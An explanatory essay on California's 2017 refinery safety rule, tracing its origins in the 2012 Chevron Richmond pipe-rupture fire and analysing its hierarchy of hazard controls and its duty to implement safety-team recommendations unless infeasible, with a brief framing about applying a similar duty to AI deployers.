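# California's refinery hazard-control rule and an implement-unless-infeasible duty for AI deployers

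## The 2012 Richmond refinery fire and the 2017 rule

Since 1 October 2017, California has required its oil refineries to study their process hazards and look for remedies in a fixed order of preference, from removing the hazard down to written procedures. A refinery must then carry out its analysis team's recommendations unless it shows in writing that one of a few permitted grounds for refusal, such as infeasibility, applies. The requirement is in Title 8, section 5189.1 of the California Code of Regulations (the 2017 rule), which protects refinery workers. A parallel rule protects the public. A similar duty could also apply to organisations that use AI systems. How well it would suit them depends on what the refinery rule requires and what kind of failure prompted it.

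### The fire and the pipe

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, on San Francisco Bay. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue fines, published three reports on the accident. The last, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), gives the fullest account of the day.

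The eight-inch pipe carried light gas oil away from the column that separates crude oil into its fractions. It was already leaking, and firefighters were stripping off insulation to find the hole. Some of them believed the oil inside was about 130°F, when it was close to 640°F. A few people on the scene recommended shutting the unit down but left the decision to the managers present, and nobody used the formal authority to stop work. When the pipe gave way, the oil partly vaporised into a cloud that engulfed 19 employees. The cloud ignited about two minutes later. Eighteen of the employees had just got clear, and the last, a firefighter inside a fire engine, made his way out through the flames in full protective gear. Six employees suffered minor injuries.

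Smoke and vapour spread over the surrounding towns, where the authorities told residents to stay indoors for four and a half hours. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people sought medical treatment for breathing problems, chest pain, sore throats and headaches. Hospitals admitted about 20 of them. Later documents repeat the 15,000 figure, which counts everyone who sought treatment, whatever the diagnosis.

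Sulfidation corrosion had thinned the pipe wall from the inside. It occurs at every refinery handling crude, because sulfur compounds in the hot oil react with iron in the steel. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode this way up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. The length of pipe that burst contained 0.01 per cent silicon, while the elbow joint directly upstream contained 0.16 per cent and had thinned considerably less. Chevron had historically measured thickness at fittings such as that elbow, so its readings understated how much the straight runs had thinned.

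According to the draft of the first report, CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), the section of pipe lost about a third of its wall thickness between 1976, when it was installed, and 2002. Over the next ten years, it lost a further 57 per cent of the original thickness near the point of rupture. Sulfur and heat both speed up this kind of corrosion. The sulfur content of the refinery's crude rose by nearly 85 per cent between 1984 and 2012, and the temperature of the oil drawn into the line rose from 625°F in 1992 to 680°F in 2002.

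### Ten years of advice

People inside Chevron knew much of this. The CSB counted at least six recommendations made between 2002 and 2011 to inspect the line more closely or replace it with a higher-chromium steel that resists this kind of corrosion.

An inspector X-rayed the line in 2002, estimated that the piping had four years left, and asked for a better alloy at the next turnaround (a planned shutdown for maintenance), due in 2007. Managers praised the find as "a save" but did not add the thinned section to the inspection programme, and nobody measured it again. In 2006 a team of engineers called for inspection of the whole line with continuous monitors, but Chevron fitted the monitors to a stretch that did not include the weak section. At the 2007 turnaround the inspector asked for replacement of the entire line, and the planners approved only the part downstream of the pumps. In 2009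 Chevron's own corrosion experts advised measuring every component on high-risk lines. Refinery staff ranked this line as high risk but proposed replacing it instead. The planners rejected the replacement, and nobody took the recommended measurements. Two more requests for better steel failed before the 2011 turnaround.

The CSB attributed Chevron's repeated failure to act on its experts' sound advice mostly to the way the company planned turnarounds. A planning group judged each request against criteria in the company's Framing Document, which favoured urgent work supported by inspection data. The data came largely from the slow-corroding fittings and indicated that the line could run safely until 2016. The planners did not treat a warning from metallurgists about a type of steel as a reason to override those data, and they did not have the thinned section measured again before ruling in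 either 2007 or 2011. Staff who wanted the pipe replaced could appeal informally to a more senior manager, but none did. Chevron had also made no senior manager answerable for the experts' advice, and the job of getting it carried out fell to employees with no authority over decisions or money.

Insurance Journal's *Extensive Corrosion* (2013) reported the response of Ellen Widess, then chief of Cal/OSHA, the state agency that enforces worker-safety law, to the laboratory results on the pipe. She said Chevron already knew that the pipe "was severely corroded and should have been replaced". Cal/OSHA cited the company, which settled the citations in 2017. Chevron Richmond (2013) described the causes as "multifaceted", based on an investigation that included outside experts and members of the United Steelworkers union. The two accounts are compatible, because a series of refusals that were each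 defensible on their own is a multifaceted cause and also shows that the company did not act on what it knew.

### What the law asked for in 2012

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the official justification for the new rule, explains its vocabulary term by term.

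A *process* is any refinery activity that involves a highly hazardous material. The term also covers connected and nearby equipment, such as a cooling tower whose failure could upset the unit it cools. A *major incident* is a fire, explosion or release of hazardous material that could kill or seriously harm someone. No one has to be hurt, so the Richmond fire qualifies even though its six injuries were minor. A *process hazard analysis* (PHA) is a team's structured study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards exist.

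Refineries had been doing PHAs for two decades by then. OSHA, the federal worker-safety agency, issued a process safety standard in 1992, and California adopted a near-copy as Title 8, section 5189. That rule covered about 1,500 sites in the state, 12 of them refineries. It required a PHA to identify, evaluate and control hazards, but the CSB pointed out that it did not require the team to look for ways to design hazards out, rank one kind of control above another, use a recognised method to test whether safeguards would work, or review how equipment might corrode. The CSB later noted in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of July 2021 that only two of the older rule's 14 elements contained any goal-setting.

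Cal/OSHA also provided little oversight. From 2006 until the fire, it carried out three planned inspections of the Richmond refinery, totaling 150 inspector hours, according to ISHN's *CSB* (2013).

### The safety review that changed nothing

However, Chevron was subject to a stricter local law. Richmond's industrial safety ordinance, nearly identical to the one in surrounding Contra Costa County, directed refineries to consider inherently safer systems, which remove or reduce a hazard by changing the process itself rather than adding layers of protection around it. The ordinance also directed refineries to "select and implement" these systems "to the greatest extent feasible", which on paper already looks like a duty to act.

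To meet this requirement, Chevron completed a county checklist during the crude unit's 2009 PHA. One prompt read "Use corrosion resistant material?" The team answered that the piping specifications included a conservative wall thickness and an allowance for corrosion, but did not mention better steel. Asked about substituting less hazardous raw materials for crude oil, it replied that those in use were "of minimal hazard". The exercise produced three recommendations, each beginning with "consider", and none addressed corrosion or the choice of metal. The same people did the checklist and the PHA, although the county's guidance was to bring in others with the right expertise. The CSB called it a "check-the-box" exercise. County inspectors had audited the refinery's work in 2011 and found that it followed the guidelines.

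The ordinance made this easy because it required a company to document in meaningful detail why it judged a safer system infeasible, but required no documentation for a claim that its plant was already inherently safe. The duty also arose only when a refinery did a process hazard analysis (PHA) or built something new, so it did not cover turnaround planning, where the real argument about the pipe was taking place.

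Richmond had two separate streams of safety work. Specialists made sound, specific recommendations that had no legal force, while the formal review had legal force but recommended nothing worth doing. This supports a duty to act as well as to analyse. But a duty simply to implement the review team's recommendations would have changed little in 2009, because a refinery can satisfy a recommendation to "consider" something by considering it. For the duty to have any effect, the analysis must also be required to produce definite proposals. The CSB concluded only that Chevron "may have" replaced the pipe if the ordinance had required a proper analysis regardless of what the refinery already had in place.

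### From recommendation to rule

In April 2013 the CSB recommended that California require refineries to document an analysis of inherently safer systems and to apply a hierarchy of controls "to the greatest extent feasible" when choosing safeguards. The stated goal was to make the risk of major accidents "as low as reasonably practicable", a British test under which a company keeps reducing risk until the next step would take grossly more effort than it is worth.

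Governor Jerry Brown had meanwhile convened a working group of 13 agencies, which released its final report, *Improving Public and Worker Safety at Oil Refineries*, on 13 February 2014. The report recommended making inherently safer technologies mandatory, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California's Final Refinery Safety Report Backs Inherently Safer Technologies* (2014). It also recommended an interagency task force to rewrite the regulations, strengthen enforcement and improve emergency response. The state had already hired new refinery inspectors by then, according to CalEPA's *Final Refinery Safety Report Calls for Greater Collaboration and Oversight* (2014). In Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Statement on California refinery safety*, CSB chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso welcomed the report and said it addressed many of the CSB's own recommendations.

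The CSB wanted to go further. Its *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* describes the "safety case" regime its staff had proposed, in which each refinery writes a report on how it meets its safety goals, and inspectors as expert as the company's own engineers review and enforce it. California kept its own approach. When the CSB released its approved regulatory report in November 2014, Cal/OSHA's draft rule already contained hierarchy of controls analyses and the phrase "the greatest extent feasible", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014). The proposed regulations were modeled on the county ordinance, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *California announces major regulatory proposal for refineries*. That is slightly surprising, given how little the ordinance had achieved at Richmond. The state published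 its formal proposal in July 2016, held a hearing that September, and announced final approval in August 2017.

The CSB accepted the result with reservations. It had asked for the new analysis at every process change, every rebuild or significant repair, and every corrective action after an incident. The 2017 rule limits those triggers to major changes, major incidents, the design of new processes, and the more serious scenarios that a PHA identifies. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* of May 2018 recorded the difference and closed the recommendation as an "acceptable alternative". The narrower wording would have mattered less at Richmond than it might seem, because the fault there was leaving an old pipe in place, not making a change. Another part of the rule would have covered the pipe, since it requires a separate hazard-control analysis of every existing process, repeated at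 least every five years.

California also declined to require refineries to submit their PHAs to the regulator for review or to publish safety information under the Title 8 rule. The CSB accepted this in 2021, reasoning that Cal/OSHA could ask for a PHA at any time and that the public had other means of access. This departs from the safety case model, because under the 2017 rule nobody outside the refinery has to read the analysis unless an inspector asks for it.

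### Two rules, two sets of agencies

California adopted two regulations in 2017. Both grew out of the task force, which assigned a single workgroup to revise the worker-safety and accidental-release programmes together, as CalEPA's *Interagency Refinery Task Force* describes.

The 2017 rule itself, in Title 8, protects employees. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (the Standards Board), the only state body with the power to make worker-safety standards, adopted it, and Cal/OSHA enforces it. Both are part of the Department of Industrial Relations. For refineries, the rule replaces the older section 5189, which still governs other plants that handle hazardous chemicals.

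The parallel rule, in Title 19, protects the public and the environment from refinery accidents. It is Program 4 of the California Accidental Release Prevention programme, or CalARP. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services led its development; the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) now oversees it, and local agencies do most of the enforcement. CalARP also requires some of the disclosure that the Title 8 rule lacks. By 30 June each year, refineries must send CalEPA and the local agency a public form on their safety performance. Messer (2026), in *Board Action Report*, cited this requirement when the CSB closed another of its Richmond recommendations.

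The two texts were meant to apply together, and a refinery must comply with both. They may not stay aligned. In November 2025, after the industry's main trade body had sued over the Title 8 rule, the Standards Board opened a proposal to amend it, which is listed in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*.

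## Ranking hazard controls and the analysis the rule requires

UCLA LOSH's one-page guide *Cal/OSHA PSM Regulation for Refineries, 2017* (2018) marks nine of the 2017 rule's 24 elements as new. One of these is the hierarchy of hazard controls analysis (HCA), in subsection (l). In an HCA, a team lists the possible safety measures for each hazard and recommends them in a fixed order of preference.

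The HCA works alongside three other studies. In slides from the state's labour department, Wilson (2014) summed up the question each of the four answers. A PHA identifies which actions would prevent a failure. A damage mechanism review, which looks at how equipment corrodes, cracks or wears, identifies the physical hazards. The HCA determines which solutions are most effective and feasible, and a safeguard protection analysis determines whether the chosen set of solutions makes the process safe.

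### The five ranks

The California Department of Industrial Relations publishes the text of the rule, which defines five ranks of measure. From most to least preferred, they are:

| Rank | What it covers | The rule's example |
|---|---|---|
| First order inherent safety measure | Anything that eliminates a hazard | Replacing a toxic chemical with a non-toxic one that does the same job |
| Second order inherent safety measure | Anything that makes a hazard less severe or a release less likely, without add-on safety devices | Redesigning a hot, high-pressure system to run at ambient temperature and pressure |
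| Passive safeguard | A design feature that makes a hazard less frequent or less harmful, with no device having to operate | A diked wall around a tank of flammable liquid |
| Active safeguard | Controls, alarms and other systems that detect a departure from normal operation and respond to it | A pump that a high-level switch shuts off |
| Procedural safeguard | Policies, operating procedures, training, checks and emergency response | Procedures for hot work, such as welding |

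The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board illustrated the three kinds of safeguard with a tank that could burst from excess pressure. A wall thick enough to withstand the highest pressure the system can reach is a passive safeguard. A relief valve is an active safeguard, and an instruction to operators to lower the pressure when an alarm sounds is a procedural one.

The order depends on the type of measure, not its measured performance. In the HCA, first order measures count as the most effective and procedural safeguards as the least. This could be wrong in a particular case, since a dependable automatic shut-off may well cut risk more than a small drop in operating temperature. But because the order is fixed, a refinery cannot rank a training course above a design change by estimating that the course would work better.

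The top rank was easier to reach in a draft of the rule. Cal/OSHA's *Draft PSM Regulatory Text* (2014) took its hierarchy from a 2009 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering industry body, and defined a first order measure as one "eliminating or reducing the hazard". Its example was replacing a flammable chemical with another that evaporates less readily and burns over a narrower range of concentrations. Under the final rule, that swap would be second order at best, because the new chemical still burns. Few first order measures are therefore available for a refinery's main units, where the raw material is flammable.

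Eliminating one hazard can introduce another. The Standards Board gave the example of replacing hydrofluoric acid with sulfuric acid in an alkylation unit, which makes a high-octane component of petrol. The change makes the process inherently safer but can create new dangers for maintenance workers. For this reason, an HCA must include a written analysis of human factors (how well the work suits the people doing it) where relevant.

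### Permanent and inseparable

Under the rule, a process is inherently safer if it eliminates or reduces the hazards of its materials or operations and the change is "permanent and inseparable from the material or operation". One way to apply the test is to ask whether the protection could fail while the process carried on as before. A dike can crack, a switch can stick and an operator can forget a step while the oil keeps flowing at the same pressure. Designing the process to run at low pressure passes the test because the protection is part of the process itself.

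Engineers usually pursue inherent safety by substituting a less hazardous material, minimising the quantity of hazardous material, moderating the process conditions or simplifying the equipment. Substitution can be a first order measure if it eliminates the hazard. The other three are usually second order. Some common refinery improvements are harder to classify as first or second order.

Replacing a large tank with a small one is a second order measure because it permanently reduces the amount of material that can burn. A standing instruction to keep the large tank half full would achieve the same reduction on a normal day, but it is a procedural safeguard. If a level switch enforces the limit, the safeguard is active.

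A remotely operated valve, which operators can close from the control room, limits how much escapes from a leaking line, so its effect resembles that of a smaller inventory. But it is an active safeguard, because it is an add-on device that has to work at the right moment. If it closes only when an operator decides to close it, it also depends on a procedure.

Better pipe metal is the hardest of the three to place, and the most important given what happened at Richmond. Steel with more chromium fits the definition of a second order measure because it makes a release less likely without any add-on device. It also fits the definition of a passive safeguard because it is an equipment design feature that makes failure less frequent without any device having to operate. The Standards Board classed a thicker tank wall as passive, and discussed chromium and stainless steel pipe under damage mechanism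 reviews but did not rank it.

The case for second order seems stronger, because the metal's resistance to corrosion lasts as long as the pipe is in use, whereas corrosion uses up extra thickness. But the oil inside is just as hot and flammable as before, and the better steel still corrodes, only more slowly. A team could defend either answer, and its choice affects how much it must recommend, because the rule sets a stricter standard for inherent safety than for safeguards.

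### When a refinery must do an HCA

Every existing process needs an HCA. Refineries had to complete half of them by 1 October 2020 and the rest by 1 October 2022, and they must update and revalidate each one at least every five years. The HCA must be a standalone study, but the team has to review the PHA while doing it, and the refinery may run the two on the same schedule.

A refinery must document its order of priority for PHAs and damage mechanism reviews, taking into account factors such as the process's operating history. The rule does not require this for HCAs of existing processes, so a refinery that did not follow its PHA schedule could have left its most dangerous units until the second deadline.

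Four other events require an HCA:

- A PHA team makes recommendations about a scenario that could lead to a major incident.
- Investigators make recommendations after a major incident.
- The refinery proposes a major change.
- Engineers design or review a new process, unit or facility, or the equipment for one.

A major change can be a new process, new process equipment, a new highly hazardous material, any operation outside the established safe limits, or any alteration that creates or worsens a process safety hazard. A replacement that meets the original design specification does not count as a change. The Standards Board gives the example of a corroded gate valve replaced with another manufacturer's valve of the same specification. By the same logic, a refinery could replace a worn length of carbon steel pipe with new carbon steel pipe without an HCA, and would not have to consider better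 steel until the five-yearly analysis.

The refinery must do an HCA before it makes a major change. Before it starts up a new process, it must do an HCA and implement or resolve the recommendations. In a comment reproduced in CalEPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), Contra Costa County's regulator calls the period before new equipment goes in "the absolute best time to do the HCA". At that stage, the refinery can choose a different metal or a smaller vessel on a drawing, which is much cheaper than replacing one already in service.

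After a PHA or an accident investigation, the refinery need only do the HCA "in a timely manner". Cal OES, the emergency services office that developed the parallel CalARP rule, explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it expected refineries to finish quickly enough to leave time for corrective action. Neither rule sets a number of days.

### Who takes part

The HCA team must have expertise in engineering and process operations. One member must know the HCA method in use, and at least one must be an operating employee who currently works on the process and has specific experience with it. A PHA team can instead fill the operating employee's place with someone who provides training in the unit.

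The HCA team must consult experts in corrosion and other damage, process chemistry and control systems only "as necessary". Metallurgists had the crucial knowledge at Richmond, but the rule does not guarantee them a place on the team. Their findings should still reach it indirectly, because a damage mechanism review must include members with expertise in how equipment fails, the PHA must take the review into account, and the HCA team must read the PHA. But a warning will reach the team this way only if both the review and the PHA include it.

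Subsection (q) requires the refinery to consult employees and their representatives when it writes a plan for employees to take part "throughout all phases" of the HCA and the other safety studies. If there is a union, it may choose which employees sit on the teams. Otherwise, the employer must work out a selection procedure with its employees.

Employees and their representatives are also entitled to see all the documents and information the refinery develops or collects under the rule, including trade secrets, though the employer may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The Standards Board listed unit design specifications, metallurgy reports, accident investigations and near-miss reports as examples of possible trade secrets. A worker with access to the metallurgy reports can check a claim that a pipe is sound against the findings of the company's own specialists.

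Subsection (q) also covers immediate danger. The refinery's procedures must let any employee, including contractors' employees, refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious harm, and let the qualified operator in charge shut down a unit. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must reply in writing within 30 days.

The 2017 text requires effective worker participation but does not specify how much notice workers must get before a meeting. Contra Costa's regulator told CalEPA that it had seen invitations sent five minutes beforehand, and others emailed only to a union representative who was off duty that day. It also described refineries delaying a meeting about a disputed change until the change's opponents were off shift. The regulator wanted the parallel CalARP rule to require 72 hours' notice. CalEPA declined because circumstances vary between refineries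 and each refinery's participation plan could address notice. That leaves workers to negotiate the notice period with the refineries.

### From search to report

The team first gathers the data relevant to risk. It then identifies and prioritises the risks from each process safety hazard, meaning any hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. For each hazard, it must identify, analyse and document "all inherent safety measures and safeguards", starting with first order measures and working down.

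Contra Costa Health's *Inherently Safer Systems Analysis* (2024), the county's guidance on its own ordinance, describes the HCA as "very similar" to the county's version, except that the HCA works from the top of the hierarchy down and the county's version works from the bottom up. A refinery whose top-down analysis satisfies the CalARP rule also satisfies the intent of the ordinance. Teams must now document every option, so a team that left better steel off its list, as Chevron's did in 2009, would have an incomplete analysis.

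The team must also analyse publicly available information on measures that the refining industry and related industries have "achieved in practice", and on measures that a federal, state or local California agency has required or recommended in a regulation or report. This includes recommendations in the CSB's accident reports. The Standards Board wanted teams to have enough information to make effective, feasible recommendations consistent with best practice.

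Contra Costa's regulator considers the information from this search hard to obtain and of little use, because what works best at one refinery may not work at another. It said so when supporting an amendment to the same step in the parallel CalARP rule, which is among the changes in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2026). The objection is fair for details of design but weaker on whether something can be done at all. If one refinery has run a similar line in chromium steel for twenty years, that is good evidence that another could.

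The team then writes its recommendations for each hazard, again in order. The team must recommend first order measures that eliminate hazards "to the greatest extent feasible", and second order measures that reduce any remaining hazards to the same extent. The wording changes for passive, active and procedural safeguards, which must each "effectively reduce" the remaining risks.

The team must keep recommending inherent safety measures until nothing further is feasible, even if the process already seems safe enough, but it can stop adding safeguards once the reduction in risk is "effective," which the rule does not define or quantify. If better pipe steel counts as a second order inherent safety measure, the team must recommend it wherever it is feasible, whereas a patch might be enough if the steel counts as a passive safeguard.

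The ranks are also cumulative. Each deals with the risk that remains after the one above it, so an HCA will normally end with a combination of measures.

The team must complete a report within 90 calendar days of developing its recommendations, and the refinery must keep the report for the life of the process. The report must describe the team's expertise and method, the hazards, the measures the team analysed, and why it recommended the ones it did. The rule's list of required contents does not include reasons for leaving a measure out. A team could describe chromium steel as an option, recommend more inspections and justify them, without saying why it did not recommend the steel. If the steel was feasible, the team would have broken the rule, but an inspector would have to infer that from what the report left out.

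The duty's dependence on recommendations is a weakness. The refinery has to justify rejecting a control that its team proposes, but the team makes the first judgement about what is feasible, and the refinery does not have to justify omitting a control that nobody proposed.

### A corroding pipe at each rank

The Standards Board applied the ranking to the example of a pipe that heat and sulfur are thinning from the inside, the kind of corrosion that caused the Richmond fire.

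A first-order measure would replace the hazardous material in the pipe with a harmless one. For a line carrying crude oil or one of its fractions, this would mean giving up refining, so a team will nearly always have to consider lower-ranked measures. It must still record that it considered replacement. Buying crude with less sulfur is a second-order measure because it would slow the corrosion but not eliminate it.

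As a second-order measure, the refinery would change the process conditions to make corrosion less intense or less likely, for example by running the line cooler. This could affect what the unit produces. The Board's example does not mention better steel at any rank, which is odd because Chevron's own inspector had asked for it.

The Board's passive safeguard is to weld patches over the thinning sections. Its active safeguard is automated probes that monitor corrosion continuously, and its procedural safeguard is routine inspection of the pipe's thickness. The probes and inspections only produce warnings, which somebody has to act on.

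Patches, probes and inspections also depend on someone knowing where the pipe is thin. At Richmond, both the monitors and the routine inspections missed the weak section. Cooler oil or better steel protects the whole length of the pipe, including the parts nobody has measured.

### Several safeguards with one cause of failure

Refineries normally rely on several safeguards at once, and the rule requires them to estimate how well the combination works. For each PHA scenario that could lead to a major incident, the refinery must complete a safeguard protection analysis within six months of the PHA. The analysis must use a quantitative or semi-quantitative method, or an equally effective one, and draw on the site's own failure rates or, if those are unavailable, on industry rates.

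A common method is Layer of Protection Analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the initiating cause by the chance that each safeguard fails. All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose that, without any safeguards, a certain pipe would thin to the point of bursting once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. The refinery has a patching programme, corrosion probes and routine inspections, and each fails to prevent the burst one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the expected frequency is:

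0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

The calculation gives an excellent result for three mediocre safeguards, but it is valid only if one safeguard's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

Suppose all three safeguards rely on the same survey to decide where to patch, where to fit probes and where to measure. In 5 per cent of cases the survey misses the weak section, and all three fail together. Each also fails on its own often enough to keep its total failure rate at one in ten. The chance that all three fail rises from 0.001 to slightly over 0.05.

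| Invented case | Chance that all three safeguards fail | Expected frequency of a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.001 | Once in 10,000 years |
| A shared survey causes half of each safeguard's failures | About 0.05 | About once in 200 years |
| The same shared survey, but better steel makes dangerous thinning ten times rarer | About 0.05 | About once in 2,000 years |

The shared survey makes a burst about fifty times more frequent, even though each safeguard on its own still fails one time in ten. Measuring each safeguard's failure rate separately would not reveal the problem. A fourth safeguard that relied on the same survey would barely help, because the survey would still cause all four to fail in 5 per cent of cases.

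The rule addresses this by requiring independent protection layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating cause. A team that noticed the shared survey could count the patches, probes and inspections as only one layer. It would then estimate one burst every hundred years. That is somewhat too pessimistic on these figures, but it would rightly push the team to look for something else. A patch may also fail the independence test by itself, because one made of the same steel would start to corrode once the oil reached it.

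The requirement depends on somebody noticing the connection, and safeguards that look separate on an engineering diagram can share a survey, a contractor or a maintenance budget. Better steel would not remove the connection, but it improves the result in the last row by making dangerous thinning rarer, whether or not the survey has found the weak section.

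## The duty to carry out what the analysis team recommends

Subsection (x) of the 2017 rule requires a refinery to act on what its safety teams recommend. In the California Department of Industrial Relations' published text, the duty covers six kinds of study: PHAs, safeguard protection analyses, damage mechanism reviews, HCAs, incident investigations, and compliance audits, in which the refinery checks every three years whether it is following the rule. If a PHA team makes a recommendation about a possible major incident, an HCA team must consider it first.

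Including damage mechanism reviews matters for a case like Richmond, where managers were free to turn down their own experts' requests for better steel. A damage mechanism review must now recommend ways to prevent the damage it finds, and the refinery has to treat those recommendations the same way as an HCA team's. The metallurgists' advice therefore has legal force even if the HCA team ignores it.

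Subsection (x) still does not cover an inspector acting alone, who can instead file a written hazard report. The employer must promptly correct any hazard that could cause death or serious harm.

### The grounds for refusal

An employer may reject a recommendation only if it "can demonstrate in writing" that the analysis behind the recommendation contains material factual errors, that the recommendation is not relevant to process safety, or that the recommendation is infeasible. The employer cannot deem a recommendation infeasible solely because of its cost.

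The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board described a material factual error as one that "substantively alters the foundation or essential meaning of a recommendation". It gave the example of a damage mechanism review that used inaccurate metallurgy data or out-of-date operating conditions. A difference of professional opinion should not qualify, but a company could present one as an error. For instance, Chevron's planners could have cited their misleading thickness readings and written that the people asking for new steel were wrong about the pipe's condition. Only someone who knew where the readings came from would have seen the flaw.

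The Board's example of an irrelevant recommendation is a proposal to cool a control room with central air conditioning instead of an evaporative cooler, though the Board wrote only that the employer "might conclude" it was irrelevant. Even this example is debatable, because the rule's human factors analysis must cover the physical challenges of the work environment, and an operator in an overheated room may respond badly to an alarm.

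An employer cannot reject a recommendation on the ground that the process is already safe enough. The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), the trade body that later sued over the Title 8 rule, wanted the parallel CalARP rule to let owners reject a recommendation if another measure gave "a sufficient level of protection", and decline anything not needed to reduce risk. Cal OES refused. It replied, in the rulemaking record that CalEPA publishes, that management decisions of this kind had "led in part to the Chevron, Richmond fire" and that the regulation existed to prevent them.

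This is the main difference between subsection (x) and an ordinary risk assessment, in which a company can stop once it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The team may make a similar judgement when it recommends safeguards, but the employer cannot then refuse those safeguards because it considers the risk acceptable without them.

### Substitutes

An employer can also change a recommendation if it shows in writing that its alternative provides "an equivalent or higher order of inherent safety". If the team recommended a safeguard, the employer may use a different one that is at least as effective.

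Suppose a team recommends chromium steel for a corroding line and classes it as a second order measure. The refinery could run the line cooler instead, because that is also a second order measure. It could not substitute welded patches or corrosion probes, however many it installed. If the team had classed the steel as a passive safeguard, the refinery could use patches if it showed that they protected workers equally well.

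The wording leaves some doubt about how good a substitute must be, because a measure's order doesn't show how much it improves safety. Lowering the temperature by a few degrees and replacing the whole line in better steel could both count as second order, so a literal reader might let the refinery replace a large improvement with a small one. The Standards Board explained that the clause is meant to keep less protective solutions from replacing more protective ones, which counts against that reading.

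A refinery might also want to replace an automatic shut-off with a written procedure that is just as reliable according to its data. The rule seems not to allow this, because it treats procedural safeguards as the least effective "for purposes of this section". Cal OES's original explanation of the CalARP rule, quoted in WSPA's comments, excluded any substitute lower on the hierarchy than the team's measure.

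### Comment, decision and responsibility

The employer must document every recommendation it rejects or changes. It must communicate each rejection or change to the team members on site for comment and make it available to those off site. It must then keep their written comments, record a final decision on every recommendation and tell the team what it decided.

The team cannot veto the decision, and the employer does not have to answer the comments. The employer must, however, reply within 60 days to employees' written comments on a compliance audit.

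Owners do not have to record spoken objections. The first CalARP draft required them to document comments from all team members. WSPA objected that some employees did not want their concerns on file, and Cal OES limited the requirement to written comments. This protects those employees, but it also means that a whole team could object in a meeting without any record of it.

For each recommendation it accepts, the employer must set out a corrective action, a completion date and the person responsible. It must also designate the refinery manager as the person with "authority and responsibility" for compliance with the whole rule. The person responsible for a corrective action may have as little power as the staff who handled the experts' advice at Richmond, but the refinery manager has more.

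### Deadlines and delay

The deadline depends on which study produced the corrective action and whether the work requires a shutdown:

| Corrective action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| From a PHA, safeguard protection analysis, damage mechanism review or HCA, with no shutdown needed | 30 months after the study is complete |
| From a compliance audit or incident investigation | 18 months after the audit or investigation is complete |
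| Any that requires a process shutdown | The first regularly scheduled turnaround after the study is complete |

An action that follows an accident investigation and requires a shutdown fits both of the last two rows, and the rule does not specify which deadline applies. It also sets no time limit for the employer to accept or reject a recommendation. But the 30- and 18-month deadlines run from the end of the study, so a refinery that takes a year to decide has a year less to do the work.

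An employer can miss any of these deadlines if it demonstrates in writing that meeting the deadline is infeasible. The CalARP draft had no such exception for incident investigations. Tesoro, a refining company, argued that time limits encourage refineries to choose the measures they can finish soonest over those that best suit the hazard. WSPA said that measures higher in the hierarchy often need engineering work first. Cal OES then added the exception. These objections were reasonable, since a refinery can rewrite a procedure in weeks but may need years to redesign a unit. However, the exception also makes delay easiest to justify for the most ambitious measures.

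To move a completion date, the employer must carry out a management of change review, the documented check a refinery makes before altering a process. WSPA wanted refineries to use their own deferral procedures instead, warning that "countless" reviews of minor date changes would distract from real hazards. Cal OES replied that repeated deferral of a pipe replacement had been a significant cause of the Richmond fire "despite the refinery's deferral process".

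If an employer cannot meet the time limit, it must record why, write a revised timeline, plan how to make both available to the affected employees, and finish the work as soon as possible. It must also provide interim safeguards that are "sufficient to ensure employee safety and health" until the permanent correction is in place.

Even when no deadline has been missed, the employer must promptly correct a process safety hazard, either permanently or with interim safeguards. The Richmond pipe shows why this is necessary. If a review team had recommended replacement in 2002 under today's rule, the turnaround deadline alone would have let the refinery run the pipe until 2007, a year beyond the inspector's estimate of its life. The interim-safeguard duty would have required some protection in the meantime, such as patches or repeated measurement of the thin section.

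The rule does not define "sufficient" or apply the hierarchy of controls to interim safeguards, so a refinery could rely on inspections until it carries out the recommendation. The rule also does not limit how many times an employer can extend a completion date. Repeated extensions could leave an interim safeguard in place for years, although each one would need its own review and written reasons.

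### What "adopt unless infeasible" leaves out

A common shorthand for this duty is "adopt unless infeasible". It omits the other grounds for rejecting a recommendation, factual error and irrelevance, and the right to substitute another measure. More importantly, it suggests that a refinery must adopt every feasible measure or justify refusing it, when subsection (x) applies only to measures a team has recommended.

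A refinery must carry out each recommendation by its deadline unless it shows in writing that the recommendation rests on a material factual error, is irrelevant to process safety, or is infeasible for reasons beyond cost alone. It may also substitute another measure that meets the rule's test of equal or better protection.

The chromium steel example shows how much depends on the team:

| What happens to the steel | What the employer must demonstrate under subsection (x) |
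|---|---|
| The team recommends it and the refinery rejects it | One of the three grounds for refusal |
| The team recommends it and the refinery runs the line cooler instead | That the alternative is of an equal or higher order |
| The team analyses it but does not recommend it | Nothing |
| The team never considers it | Nothing |

In the last two cases, the refinery may have broken subsection (l), which governs the HCA itself, but there would be no written refusal for an inspector to examine.

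WSPA argued in 2016 that listing measures and recommending them were the same step. Cal OES replied that a team first identifies and analyses measures, then develops recommendations to implement them. On that view, a team should normally recommend the measures it has listed. But a short list of recommendations does not prove evasion, because Cal OES also accepted that an HCA of an existing unit might find nothing feasible at the top of the hierarchy, as long as the analysis supported that finding.

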